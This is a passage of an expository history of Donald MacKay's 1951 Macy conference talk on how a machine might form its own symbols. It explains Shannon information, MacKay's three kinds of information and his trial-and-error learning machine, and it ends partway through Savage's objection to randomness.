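# Donald MacKay at the 1951 Macy Conference and "In Search of Basic Symbols"

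## The eighth Macy conference and MacKay's invitation

"In Search of Basic Symbols" is a talk that the British physicist Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987) gave in New York in March 1951, at the eighth of the Macy conferences on cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced the name in a 1948 book. MacKay asked how a machine could form its own concepts instead of working with symbols supplied by its designer. He outlined such a machine and presented a theory of information broader than the one engineers were then adopting. Most of his listeners had been arguing with one another about brains and machines for years.

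### The conferences and their printed record

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored ten of these meetings between 1946 and 1953. Frank Fremont-Smith organised them for the foundation, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired all ten. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a summary compiled from later histories, puts the original core group at 21 members. They included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. Guests came by invitation to particular meetings.

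The group first met under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". In feedback, the result of an action guides the next action, as in a thermostat. The group went through two more titles before 1949, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer who found the current title dauntingly long, proposed Wiener's word "cybernetics", and the others agreed.

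Steve Joshua Heims, in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), credits the series with helping significantly to develop both the human and the natural sciences in the United States, but some participants thought less of it. Max Delbrück, a geneticist the group had hoped to recruit in 1948, later called that year's meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Even McCulloch, summing up after the last conference, said the most notable agreement was only that members knew one another a bit better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

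The format let participants interrupt a speaker with questions and objections, so a paper could turn into a general argument well before its end. The first five meetings have no published proceedings. From the sixth onward, von Foerster edited the transactions, with Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber as assistant editors, and printed the discussion along with the papers. Pias (2016) collected these volumes in one modern edition, *Cybernetics*.

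The transactions are the closest thing there is to a record of what people said to MacKay, but they were edited and can leave out parts of what happened. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, retell von Foerster's memory of a 1952 talk by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in which the engineer Julian Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence. Von Foerster worried about what he would do with "this stupid business" in the transcript, so he asked McCulloch to hold all questions until the end. McCulloch did, and the printed version doesn't show the interruptions. By 1953 the editors had given up on the format and published papers without discussion, but the 1951 volume includes the objections to MacKay's talk.

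### The programme of March 1951

The eighth conference met on 15 and 16 March 1951. The contents list in Pias gives six presentations, in this order:

| Speaker | Printed title | Approximate length in the modern edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bavelas, psychologist | Communication Patterns in Problem-Solving Groups | 33 pages |
| Ivor A. Richards, literary critic | Communication Between Men: The Meaning of Language | 34 pages |
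| Lawrence S. Kubie, psychoanalyst | Communication Between Sane and Insane: Hypnosis | 30 pages |
| Herbert G. Birch, researcher on animal behaviour | Communication Between Animals | 28 pages |
| Claude Shannon, mathematician | Presentation of a Maze-Solving Machine | 6 pages |
| Donald M. MacKay, physicist | In Search of Basic Symbols | 31 pages |

Four talks on communication among living creatures came before two on machines. MacKay's contribution also includes an appendix on the nomenclature of information theory, with a glossary and an index of terms. The editors evidently thought readers would need help with the vocabulary. Their introductory note suggests that information theory was to be a major theme of the meeting, but Husbands and Holland point out that MacKay's was the only paper that dealt with it explicitly.

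The American Society for Cybernetics describes a presentation on decision theory by the statistician Leonard Savage, to which McCulloch objected that real decisions seldom reduce to a single scale of value. But the printed contents include no paper by Savage. Perhaps the editors dropped it, or perhaps Savage spoke at length during somebody else's session.

The guests were Birch, Richards, Shannon, MacKay, the psychiatrist David Rioch and John Bowman, who returned a year later to speak on Boolean functions. According to the same summary, the regular members who took part included McCulloch, Savage, Bavelas, Kubie, Bigelow, the logician Walter Pitts and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener and von Neumann, according to the summary, had dropped out by then, so two of the most famous figures in cybernetics were absent when MacKay spoke.

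It also lists Bateson as absent, though this may not be reliable. The society's compilers describe their guest list as definitive but not their record of members, which they pieced together from absences and first appearances that later historians happened to mention. The printed contents for 1951 include no paper by Bateson, which is consistent with his absence but doesn't prove it, because most members attended most meetings without giving a paper. Bateson was probably not there, and nothing in this evidence links him to any remark in the 1951 discussions.

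Birch distinguished mere interaction between animals from "true communication", which he said involved anticipation, intention and the use of symbols. Rosenblueth and Bigelow attacked the distinction as mentalist, meaning that it explained behaviour by unobservable mental events. Kubie had heard similar complaints for years, especially from Pitts. These objections matter for MacKay because he was about to speak to the same people about concepts and meaning, though as a physicist with a circuit in mind.

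### Two ideas most of the room shared

In 1948 Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had published a way to measure information for the purposes of communication engineering. Suppose that a receiver knows in advance which messages might come and how probable each one is. The arrival of one message excludes all the others, and the less probable it was, the more it excludes. For a message of probability $p$ the amount of information is

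$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

and the unit is the bit. If there are 32 equally likely messages, each has probability 1/32, and since 2 multiplied by itself five times makes 32, picking one of them takes 5 bits. Five is also the number of yes-or-no questions that someone would need in order to find the message: the first cuts 32 candidates to 16, and the next four cut them to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

When the probabilities differ, Shannon took the average over all the messages, weighting each by how often it occurs:

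$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A message chosen from four with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 carries 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits if all four are equally likely, because the receiver can guess it more easily.

The calculation does not depend on what the messages are about. Choosing one of 32 equally likely messages takes 5 bits, whether they are love letters or share prices. This is useful for designing a telephone cable, which has to carry whatever the customers say.

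The group had heard about these ideas directly from Shannon in March 1950, when he spoke on the redundancy of printed English, or how far the earlier letters of a text allow a reader to predict the later ones. McCulloch, the conference's chairman, had already extended the measure, which ignores content, from cables to minds. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, he takes a version he credits to Wiener, also the logarithm of the reciprocal of a probability, and proposes to treat ideas as information in this sense. He then draws a general limit on thought from it: "information may not increase on going through brains, or computing machines". He made this argument some time before anyone asked MacKay to speak.

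The participants also shared a model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts had published in 1943. The model is much simpler than a real neuron. At each tick of a clock, a McCulloch-Pitts neuron either fires or stays silent, depending on whether the signals that reached it one tick earlier add up to a fixed threshold.

A cell C has incoming fibres from two other cells, A and B. Each fibre delivers one unit when its cell fires, and C has a threshold of two. If only A or only B fires, C receives one unit and stays silent. If both fire together, C receives two units and fires at the next tick, so its firing follows the logical rule for "and". With a threshold of one, the same wiring gives "or". Fibres that block firing make it possible to build "not", and these three pieces can be combined to build every formula of elementary logic.

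According to Husbands and Holland, the last part of McCulloch and Pitts's paper aimed to show that a net of such cells is equivalent to a Turing machine, the abstract device that Alan Turing had defined in 1936 to capture what any step-by-step procedure can do. McCulloch said in 1948 that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". The model was also compatible with Shannon's measure. A cell that is as likely to fire as not delivers exactly one bit per tick, so the same arithmetic covers nerves and telegraph lines.

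The physiologist Ralph Gerard objected at the first conference, and again at the seventh, that the brain works more by continuously varying quantities than by all-or-nothing signals. The participants never fully settled the argument over "analogical" and "digital". In 1949 von Neumann sent a message that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, and that the chemistry inside each cell must therefore contribute. This pleased the physiologists until Pitts showed that the calculation was wrong. Still, much of the agenda concerned the model of the brain as a logical machine. The American Society for Cybernetics reproduces a count by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who sorted the talks and debates of all ten conferences by subject, using categories he acknowledges are his own. Seventeen fall under the logical machine as a model of brain and computer, by far the largest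 group, and only four under information theory.

In the example above, the person drawing the diagram decided that C should stand for "A and B". MacKay's talk was about where such assignments might come from if nobody drew the diagram.

### From radar to McCulloch's laboratory

MacKay came to the study of the brain from electronics. He spent the later part of the war on radar research for the British Admiralty, then joined the physics department at King's College London, where he worked on analogue computers while preparing a doctorate. An analogue computer represents a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage, that can take any value within a range, so it resembles Gerard's picture of the nervous system more than McCulloch's. MacKay had also learned the new theories of control and information during the war, and he wanted to use them to understand nerves.

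In 1949 the London neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a dining club for people who, as Bates put it, "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". It grew to 21 members, including Turing, Ashby and the brain researcher W. Grey Walter, and MacKay was the youngest. They met mostly in a basement under a nurses' home. Bates timed the first meeting, that September, to coincide with McCulloch's visit to London, and McCulloch gave the opening talk. The members' letters show almost unanimous disappointment with it, and Bates complained of rehearsed "purple stuff".

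The visit was still a success for MacKay. He had met McCulloch over lunch that day, and according to Husbands and Holland the two became close friends and remained so until McCulloch's death in 1969. Acquaintances found the friendship odd. MacKay was a strict Calvinist, and McCulloch once tried to introduce him to alcohol, with little success. But McCulloch had begun training for the Quaker ministry, and both men approached science with philosophical questions in mind.

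McCulloch invited MacKay to spend 1951 in his laboratory at the University of Illinois in Chicago, and a Rockefeller fellowship paid for the year in the United States. Part of MacKay's work there was to test one of McCulloch's own theories. In 1947, McCulloch and Pitts had suggested that the brain recognises shapes and musical chords by rhythmically scanning the cortex, somewhat as a serial computer works through its data. MacKay's results contradicted the details of the proposed mechanism. McCulloch reported this to the last Macy conference, and was happy to have had a hypothesis about knowledge that an experiment could refute.

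The two also wrote a paper together, published in 1952, on how much information a nerve connection could transmit. The message might depend only on the presence or absence of a pulse, as in the 1943 model, or it might be carried by the interval between pulses. To take made-up numbers, if the receiving cell can distinguish eight equally likely arrival times for a pulse, the timing of that pulse carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Using realistic figures for delays and firing rates, MacKay and McCulloch calculated that timing would be the more efficient code under conditions like those in the nervous system. They thought it much more likely, though, that nerves use several properties of a pulse at once than that they rely on timing alone. The paper still removed one argument for McCulloch's own all-or-nothing picture.

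McCulloch had picked a guest who would not simply agree with him. MacKay was the first member of the Ratio Club to address a Macy conference. The neuropsychiatrist Turner McLardy, the first member to visit one, had attended in 1950 without giving a talk. Husbands and Holland write that McCulloch was first drawn to MacKay's work largely by a theory of information that MacKay had published in 1950 and that tried to find a place for meaning. McCulloch thought it suited many biological questions better than Shannon's theory did, partly because it took account of how uncertainty changes when someone repeats an observation. In March 1951 MacKay had to defend his theory with Shannon among the guests.

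## MacKay's three kinds of information and the argument over meaning

Shannon and MacKay had both taken part in an earlier meeting on the subject. In *Turing Sources*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges describes a conference on information theory held in London from 26 to 29 September 1950. Shannon was a major participant, and Turing joined in the discussion. MacKay's bibliography, *Donald MacKay – List of Publications*, includes three papers in the proceedings. One generalized a theory he had published earlier that year in the *Philosophical Magazine*, and the others concerned entropy and terminology. He revised the terminology paper for the Macy volume, where it became an appendix titled *The Nomenclature of Information Theory*, which fills 13 pages of the modern edition.

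People in Britain and America used "information theory" for different subjects. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, quotes the British engineer Colin Cherry, who explained in 1957 that in Britain the term meant a wide field that included scientific method. Elsewhere it was a synonym for communication theory, a usage Cherry thought unfortunate. So a British physicist and an American engineer could disagree about whether information theory included meaning without disagreeing about any of its results.

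MacKay came to the subject from laboratory measurement. An experimenter who wants to know exactly when something happened often has to accept a vaguer answer about its frequency, and MacKay described measurement as "choosing between reciprocally related uncertainties". He wanted to say how much an experimenter has gained from an experiment, while Shannon wanted to know how to send a message efficiently and reliably, which assumes that somebody already has the message.

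### Features, evidence and surprise

In *Quantal aspects of scientific information* (1953), the London paper as finally published, MacKay argues that writers were using "amount of information" in three different senses. He treats the result of an experiment as a pattern of logically related propositions, such as "the voltage at this instant was between 3 and 4". Two of the senses refer to numerical features of that pattern, and the other refers to how unexpected the pattern is, which "may or may not be connected with its numerical features".

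Structural information is the number of independent features that a description can distinguish. Reports from an instrument that measures temperature and pressure separately have two such features, and measuring acidity as well adds a third. The unit is the logon, a name MacKay took from the physicist Dennis Gabor, who introduced it in 1946 for the smallest separate piece of a signal. Gabor analysed signals in time and frequency together, and found that a sharper description in one meant a more blurred one in the other. According to the website Information Philosopher, Gabor saw the connection with quantum physics: multiplying the relation by Planck's constant gives an uncertainty relation between energy and time.

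Metrical information is the weight of evidence behind each feature, and its unit is the metron. MacKay drew on the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher for this idea. As Anta describes it, Fisher's measure of the information an observation gives about an unknown quantity is the reciprocal of the variance, which is the average squared error. Halving the typical error therefore multiplies the information by four. Information from independent observations also adds, so two observations of equal quality give twice as much as one.

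MacKay called the quantity in Shannon's theory "selective information". It measures, in bits, how far a message narrows a choice among possibilities with given probabilities.

A message can have a lot of one kind of information and little of another. A detailed record of 200 separate measurements, each with strong evidence behind it, has a lot of structural and metrical information, but someone who already has an exact copy gets no selective information from receiving it again. An alarm bell has only one feature, whether it rings, but if the chance of its ringing on a given night is 1 in 1,024, hearing it ring supplies 10 bits of selective information.

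### One signal measured in three ways

Suppose that an electrical signal lasts 0.1 second and has a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, meaning that its frequencies lie within a range 1,000 hertz wide. In Gabor's convention, as Anta gives it, one logon occupies an area of one half when duration is multiplied by frequency range:

$$\Delta f \, \Delta t = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The whole signal covers an area of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, so it has room for about 200 logons. (It is "about" because no signal can be strictly confined both to a band of frequencies and to a stretch of time. The approximation gets better as the area grows.)

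An engineer can divide this area in different ways. Pieces that use the full bandwidth are each 0.5 milliseconds long, and 200 of them fit into the tenth of a second. Pieces that last the full tenth of a second are each 5 hertz wide, and 200 of them fit into the band. Pieces 50 hertz wide and 10 milliseconds long form a grid of 20 by 10, which is again 200. The engineer can trade detail in time for detail in frequency, but the number of independent values, which is the structural information, stays the same.

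Now take just one of the 200 values, a voltage, and suppose that a single reading of it has a typical error of 0.4 volts. If someone makes sixteen equally good readings with independent errors and averages them, the variance falls to a sixteenth and the typical error to a quarter:

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.1 \text{ volts}$$

Averaging sixteen readings of the voltage raises the evidence, on Fisher's measure, from 1/0.16 = 6.25 to 1/0.01 = 100, a factor of sixteen. If a single reading counts as one unit of evidence, or metron, the average has 16 metrons. The structural information hasn't changed, because there is still only one voltage.

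The selective information grows much more slowly. One reading left a range of plausible voltages about four times as wide as the range that remains after sixteen. Picking one quarter of a range is a choice among four, and $\log_2 4 = 2$, so the fifteen additional readings have contributed 2 bits. In general, $n$ readings instead of one contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. Getting another 2 bits would take 256 readings in all.

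If the experimenter does the same for all 200 values, and they really are independent, the totals are as follows.

| Kind | Question it answers | Unit | Result for the whole signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How many independent features does the description distinguish? | logon | about 200 |
| Metrical | How much evidence supports the features? | metron | 3,200, counting one reading as one metron |
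| Selective | How far does the result narrow a choice among possibilities? | bit | 400 more than single readings would give |

There is an assumption in the selective figure that the others don't need. The 2 bits per value are right only if the person receiving the result had very little idea of the voltage beforehand. Suppose instead that this person could already predict it about as accurately as one reading would measure it. Then, with the usual bell-shaped errors, one reading supplies 0.5 bits and sixteen supply

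$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 17 \approx 2.04$$

bits, so the additional readings are worth about 1.54 bits instead of 2. The metron count is still sixteen to one. Selective information depends on what somebody expected, and a theorist has to decide whose expectations to use. For a telephone cable this is usually a minor point, because the engineer can take the statistics of the traffic. For people solving a problem together it matters much more.

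### Shannon's doubt about Bavelas's experiments

The issue came up at the first session of the 1951 conference, before MacKay's talk. Alex Bavelas studied how the pattern of permitted communication affects a group working on a problem. In a well-known experiment from this line of research, five people each hold a card with five of six possible symbols on it. Only one symbol appears on every card, and the group has to find it by passing written notes. The experimenter decides who may write to whom. In one arrangement everyone else writes to a central person, and in another the five form a ring and can write only to their neighbours.

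Bavelas wanted to discuss such groups in terms of information. Shannon doubted that the engineering concept suited the experiments, and suggested using "subjective probabilities", which describe how strongly a particular person expects each outcome. The engineer's probabilities instead describe how often a source produces each message over a long run.

The card problem shows why this is a substantial change. Each card lacks one symbol, and the five cards lack five different ones. A player whose card has no circle therefore knows that the answer is one of the other five symbols, and at the start has no reason to prefer any of them. A note arrives saying "my card has no star". That leaves four candidates out of five, and the player has gained

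$$\log_2 \frac{5}{4} \approx 0.32$$

bits about the answer. If the same note reaches a player who has already narrowed the answer down to star or square, it settles the matter and is worth 1 bit. A player who has already heard about the star gains nothing. Yet the cost of sending the note is the same in all these cases. If the engineer's code provides for any of six equally likely symbols, naming one of them always takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

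So Shannon's objection seems right about the engineering theory. That theory helps someone send a chosen note efficiently, but Bavelas's subjects had to work out what to tell whom. Knowing that each note carries 2.58 bits doesn't help explain why a ring of five people does better or worse than a group with a centre. Subjective probabilities do help, because they make it possible to distinguish a decisive note from a useless one.

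MacKay's theory had an answer to Shannon's doubt that went further than a change of probabilities. In the theory, Shannon's measure was one of several measures of information, so trouble applying it to Bavelas's groups was no reason to abandon information as a concept for studying people. Selective information could measure how surprising a note was to its reader. The number of distinctions the reader could make and the amount of evidence the reader had for each were separate quantities with their own units. None of these quantities was enough to determine what the note meant to the reader.

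Subjective probabilities alone can't settle that last question. If a player has narrowed the answer down to star or square, "no star" and "no square" each carry exactly 1 bit but lead to opposite answers. Using the player's probabilities instead of the source's gives the correct amount of information for that player, but the amount doesn't show which answer the message leads to.

### Meaning as an effect on the receiver

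MacKay began with representations, which are internal patterns or activities that stand for something outside the system. In ordinary communication the sender already has a representation, and the message is meant to produce a copy of it in the receiver. But in scientific observation, the observer may have to form a representation that nobody had before, or rearrange an old one. MacKay wanted a theory that covered both communication and observation.

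Shannon's measure fits the first case well. Sender and receiver share a list of possible messages, and the signal selects one. But a scientist who discovers that acidity matters has done more than pick an item from a list, because the list had no category for acidity. In MacKay's terms, the description has gained a logon. This is probably the best argument for a separate structural measure, and it mattered again when MacKay asked how a machine could acquire a concept.

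MacKay tied a message's meaning to its effect on a receiver that already has some representation of the world. A driver heading for a bridge who hears "the bridge is closed" changes route and revises the expected time of arrival. An engineer who ordered the closure takes the same message as confirmation that the crew has started. The effects can differ even when the words and the number of bits on the telephone line are identical.

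In Anta's geometric explanation of MacKay's idea, a description is an arrow in a space whose dimensions are the things the observer can describe, such as the positions and velocities of molecules. The arrow's direction represents the description's meaning. Two arrows of equal length can point in different directions, just as "no star" and "no square" can be equally informative but mean different things. A new measurement can change the arrow's direction. MacKay concluded that information theory has "a natural, precise and objectively definable place for the concept of meaning". Anta cites both the picture and this sentence from MacKay's collected papers of 1969, so the wording could be later than the New York talk. The London paper already contains the idea that a description has a pattern as well as an amount of surprise.

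MacKay counts only changes in the receiver's representation of something, so he can exclude effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as a shout waking someone who doesn't understand the language. Disbelief is harder to deal with. A person who hears "the bridge is closed" from a known liar understands the sentence but keeps driving towards the bridge. If meaning were simply the change that takes place, the sentence would mean almost nothing to this driver. A defender could say that the meaning is the change the sentence would produce if the driver accepted it. That seems reasonable, but to determine the meaning, an observer would then need to know not only what the receiver does but also what the receiver would do in circumstances that didn't arise.

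### What each side could claim

Shannon explicitly left meaning out of his theory in 1948, writing that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." This restriction makes the theory usable, because once an engineer has fixed the source and its probabilities, a message has one value regardless of who reads it or why. It also allowed Shannon to prove general results, including the theorem that suitable coding can make errors on a noisy channel arbitrarily rare as long as the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity. It is hard to see how anyone could have proved this about a quantity that varied with each listener's mood and previous reading. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) describes the result as a concept of information distinct from whatever carries it. She dislikes where this led, but the separation is a clear advantage for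 an engineer who wants to compare a cable with a radio link.

Still, the fixed value is less independent of context than it looks. Anta contrasts "HELLO" with "XVXWY": with English letter frequencies, the second string is less probable and so carries more information. But if the source is a machine that picks letters at random, each string carries

$$5 \log_2 26 \approx 23.5$$

bits. The same five letters can have different values, depending on the table of probabilities that the engineer has chosen. Context comes in through the table. After that it stays fixed, because everyone agrees to use the same table.

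The case for MacKay is that in many subjects people cannot agree on such a table without discarding what they wanted to study. A theory of problem-solving groups has to distinguish a note that settles the question from one that repeats what the group already knows. Similarly, psychologists, teachers and experimental scientists want to know what a person has learned, which depends on what the person knew before. A measure that leaves out the receiver is exact, but it doesn't measure what they want to know. The drawback of MacKay's alternative is that the theorist has to model each receiver and update the model after each message, and the numbers will be wrong if the models are.

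Shannon may not have disagreed with much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes him as saying that writers had given the word "information" different meanings, and that several of these would probably deserve "further study and permanent recognition". He wrote this for the same London symposium at which MacKay distinguished three senses of the word. By March 1951 they differed mostly over how much a theorist should try to cover with the one word, and whether a measure that included the receiver could be made to work.

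MacKay had little arithmetic to offer on the second point. Giving meaning a "precise and objectively definable place" in the theory did not yet provide a way to measure it, and as far as the known accounts of the meeting show, nobody present gave a procedure for calculating the meaning of a message to a person. The units of the 1950 theory apply when someone can list the features of a description and assess the evidence for each. A physicist can often do this for an instrument, but nobody could do it for one of Bavelas's subjects, let alone for someone listening to a conversation.

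Shannon's subjective probabilities came closest to a method. The statistician Savage was working on the foundations of this kind of probability, and in 1954 he published a book that derives it from a person's choices among gambles. If a player thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar when the answer is "star", that player's probability for "star" is one half. An experimenter could in principle ask for such prices before and after every note and calculate the bits gained. This would be slow, and the questions might well change how the players thought about the problem. It would also cover only the possibilities the experimenter had thought to ask about, so it would miss the case MacKay cared about most, in which a receiver forms a distinction that nobody had listed.

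## A machine that forms its own symbols, and the objections to it

A designer who wants a machine to reason about facts usually begins by deciding what the facts can be about. MacKay (1953), in *From Mechanism to Mind*, compares this method to the game of twenty questions. The designer lists yes-or-no questions and gives each fact a code number, in which every digit answers one question with a 1 or a 0. The machine then reasons by doing arithmetic on these numbers. Twenty questions allow $2^{20}$ codes, a little over a million, and MacKay thought such a system "ideal for handling exact information of limited variety". But the machine can't detect any feature of the world that the questions leave out.

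In *In Search of Basic Symbols*, MacKay explored what the elementary symbols of thought are and how a machine might do without a list of them from its designer. The Macy group had discussed related questions since its first conference in 1946. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Bateson asked there whether and how computers could learn, or learn to learn, and the psychologist Heinrich Klüver complained that psychology had no good model of how a brain perceives form. MacKay's proposal bears on both, because in it a symbol is something the machine learns to do.

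### Symbols made of actions

MacKay outlined a machine that was active from the start, without waiting for an input. Each of its possible actions had some probability of occurring next, and these probabilities changed with experience. When an input kept recurring, the machine tried one action after another, and whatever coped with the input became more likely the next time. The machine eventually settled into a routine for that input. MacKay called such a routine an organiser, and it could serve as the machine's own symbol for the input.

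MacKay had described much of this on 13 November 1950, four months before the conference, in a paper to the Philosophy of Science Group called "Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts". He preferred "artefact" to "machine" because "machine" had come to mean something that only carries out its designer's purposes, and using it would have settled the question in advance. The full article, *Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts*, came out in August 1951, five months after the conference.

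According to the 1950 abstract, the meaning of an input to this mechanism is "a probability-spectrum over a set of possible responses", that is, a list of the things the machine might do with the input and how likely each is. This makes MacKay's general view of meaning, as an effect on the receiver, much more definite. It also makes his view less open to the complaint that Rosenblueth and Bigelow had made about Birch's "true communication", since an engineer could in principle measure the probabilities without assuming anything about a mind.

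Some of the machine's responses are internal and change its representation of how things are. MacKay used these to distinguish recognition from reception. A camera pointed at a triangle only receives it, but for MacKay a machine recognises it when it responds with an activity of its own that matches the triangle. On this account, producing that activity is equivalent to naming the triangle, even though nobody has given the machine a name for it.

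### Learning to follow a triangle

Suppose a machine moves a point over a sheet of paper with an equilateral triangle drawn on it. The machine's three elementary actions are a short step forward, a quarter turn to the left, and a third of a full turn to the left. It can sense whether the line continues ahead. A step succeeds if it leaves the point on the line, and a turn succeeds if it leaves the point facing along the line. After a failure, the machine puts the point back and tries again.

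At first the machine picks each action with probability 1/3. A simple rule for changing this gives every action a weight of 1 in each situation and adds 1 to the weight whenever the action succeeds there. An action's probability is its share of the total weight, so after $k$ successes the right action has probability

$$\frac{1+k}{3+k}$$

At the triangle's corners, where only the third of a turn works, the probabilities develop like this:

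| Successes at corners so far | Third of a turn | Quarter turn | Step forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 37 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Each row is a probability spectrum in MacKay's sense, so it gives the meaning of a corner for the machine at that stage. A corner means nothing in particular in the first row, but by the last row it almost always means "make a third of a turn".

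If each side is four steps long, a trip round the triangle takes 12 steps and 3 turns. An untrained machine would get all 15 actions right at the first attempt about once in $3^{15}$ (14,348,907) trips. When each right action has a probability of 0.95, 46% of trips have no errors.

The machine learns quickly because it gets feedback after each action. Picking at random, it needs three attempts on average to find the right action, so even without any strengthening it completes a trip in about 45 attempts. If the only feedback were whether the whole trip had been correct, it would need more than 14 million trips on average to succeed once. The mechanism therefore depends heavily on frequent feedback, and people learn many things with far less.

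The finished routine also works on a larger triangle, where the machine takes more steps before each turn. It works on a tilted triangle too, because the turns are relative to the direction the point is facing. The 1950 abstract describes abstraction as the problem of naming something that stays the same while the inputs vary. By responding to triangles of every size in one settled way, a machine can name what they have in common without a separate device that first removes the size.

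Squares would strengthen the quarter turn instead. The machine could keep both routines if its choice at each corner depended on which turn had worked at the previous corner. In both routines, the machine goes forward until the line ends and then turns by the same amount as last time. If it strengthened this shared pattern, it would have a symbol for regular polygons in general, formed from its symbols for triangles and squares. MacKay called such results "abstractions from abstractive activity". In terms of his theory of information, the machine's description of the world would have gained a logon.

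One might object that people see a triangle at a glance, without tracing it. MacKay can answer that the matching response may be internal, and that a practised brain may run through it very fast. That seems possible for shapes, though only experiments on brains could show that it happens. The idea is harder to apply to the smell of coffee, because it isn't clear what the matching response would consist of.

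### What the designer still supplies

The triangle machine forms its concept of a triangle from experience, but someone chose its three actions and decided what counts as success. MacKay accepted that the actions were chosen for it. In his scheme, the elementary concepts are the elementary acts of response, so the machine starts with its most basic symbols and builds the others from them.

This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because three actions allow more than 14 million different sequences of fifteen. The designer doesn't choose among them, just as the people who settled the alphabet didn't choose what anyone would write with it. But the actions still limit what the machine can do, and one whose only turns are quarters and thirds can never learn to follow a hexagon.

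The success signal is a more serious problem. In a November 1952 lecture, printed as *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay imagined a printing machine with 5,000 keys, one for each word in its vocabulary. At first it punches keys at random and prints a jumble. Then it receives signals about whether its latest words make sense, and these change the probabilities of its next words, so that after "eaten my" the names of foods become more likely than those of inedible things. MacKay compared the process to natural selection. He thought the simplest way to provide the signals was to sit beside the machine as one would with a child, though in principle it could extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text.

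But a teacher who rewards sensible phrases already knows what makes sense, and so did the people who wrote the text. Much of what the printing machine learns is therefore already in the signal. The triangle example is more favourable to MacKay, because "the point is on the line" contains nothing about triangles or corners. If a signal that simple can produce a concept it doesn't contain, the machine has formed something new. Only experiments can show how far this goes, and in 1951 nobody had a machine large enough to run them.

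MacKay acknowledged that size was a difficulty. A table giving the probability of each word after every possible pair of preceding words would need $5{,}000^3$ entries, or 125 billion, while he put the number of elements in the human brain at about 10 billion. He suggested that it would be much simpler to organise the machine's activity below the level of words, as selections among "a much smaller number of basic symbols". With 30 such symbols, the same kind of table has 27,000 entries. The title of his New York talk also refers to "basic symbols", which suggests that the search had a practical reason as well as a philosophical one. He still called an artefact comparable with the brain quite impracticable, and claimed only that nothing ruled it out in principle.

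### How it differed from McCulloch and Pitts's nets

In the logical nets of 1943, the wiring determines what the firing of each cell stands for. In his 1952 lecture, MacKay gave a test for deterministic mechanisms like these. Two identical copies given identical information will always act in the same way. Two copies of the triangle machine would make different mistakes as they learned. If a task had more than one workable routine, they could end up with different symbols for the same thing.

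In the scanning theory that MacKay was testing in Chicago, the circuit recognises a shape at any size by going through many altered versions of the input and averaging over them, and the range of alterations is built into the circuit. Nothing in MacKay's machine specifies in advance which differences to ignore. The machine ignores size because the same routine succeeds on large and small triangles.

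MacKay's hosts, though, did not firmly hold the doctrine he was challenging. Their friend and colleague Jerome Lettvin writes in *Warren and Walter* that McCulloch had always known the 1943 model was "not even a caricature of any existing nervous process". Its achievement was showing that some arrangement of neuron-like parts could do the work. McCulloch came to think that its dry determinism needed an element of contingency, and he tried three-valued logic, then a probabilistic one. After 1952, in Lettvin's account, he looked for his new logic in "a kind of evolution of elements under the pressure of system requirements", an idea similar to MacKay's natural selection among routines.

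Pitts had moved even further from logic by 1951. He was studying large nets with random connections, and had shown that under a few loose constraints a pattern of activity along one edge of a net would produce a related pattern at another edge. When the input stopped changing, the output eventually became statistically stable. That year he tried to persuade Lettvin to test this on a slab of living cortex. The experiment would involve cutting the slab's connections to the rest of the brain, leaving its surface blood supply intact, and then stimulating one edge while recording from the other. It was technically difficult, and Lettvin thought the calculations would be a nightmare.

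Pitts's nets and MacKay's machine were random in different ways. Pitts's nets were wired at random, but such a net can be deterministic once it is built, so that the same input always has the same effect. MacKay put the randomness in the machine's activity, where success could gradually reduce it. A listener could accept one idea and reject the other.

Lettvin wrote his memoir long afterwards, and some details are inaccurate. For example, he remembers the Macy group spending a week each year at an inn in Princeton, but the 1951 meeting lasted two days and was held in New York. His account of the two men's changing interests is more reliable, because he worked with both of them for years.

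According to Lettvin, Pitts had no doubt that an engine could realise any clear and distinct idea, but thought somebody had to have a reasonable idea first. MacKay said something similar about artificial personalities in 1952. He thought an engineer could remedy their deficiencies as soon as anyone could specify them. He left the question of whether such a personality could ever be fully human as "Not proven", since people might never understand themselves well enough to write the specification. A machine that forms its own symbols leaves the designer less to specify, but the designer still has to supply the three actions and the success signal.

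### Savage's objection to randomness

Savage objected that the randomness in MacKay's machine added nothing. A small calculation shows why a statistician would think so. Suppose that a machine has three options, which succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it picks among them at random, with equal chances, it succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

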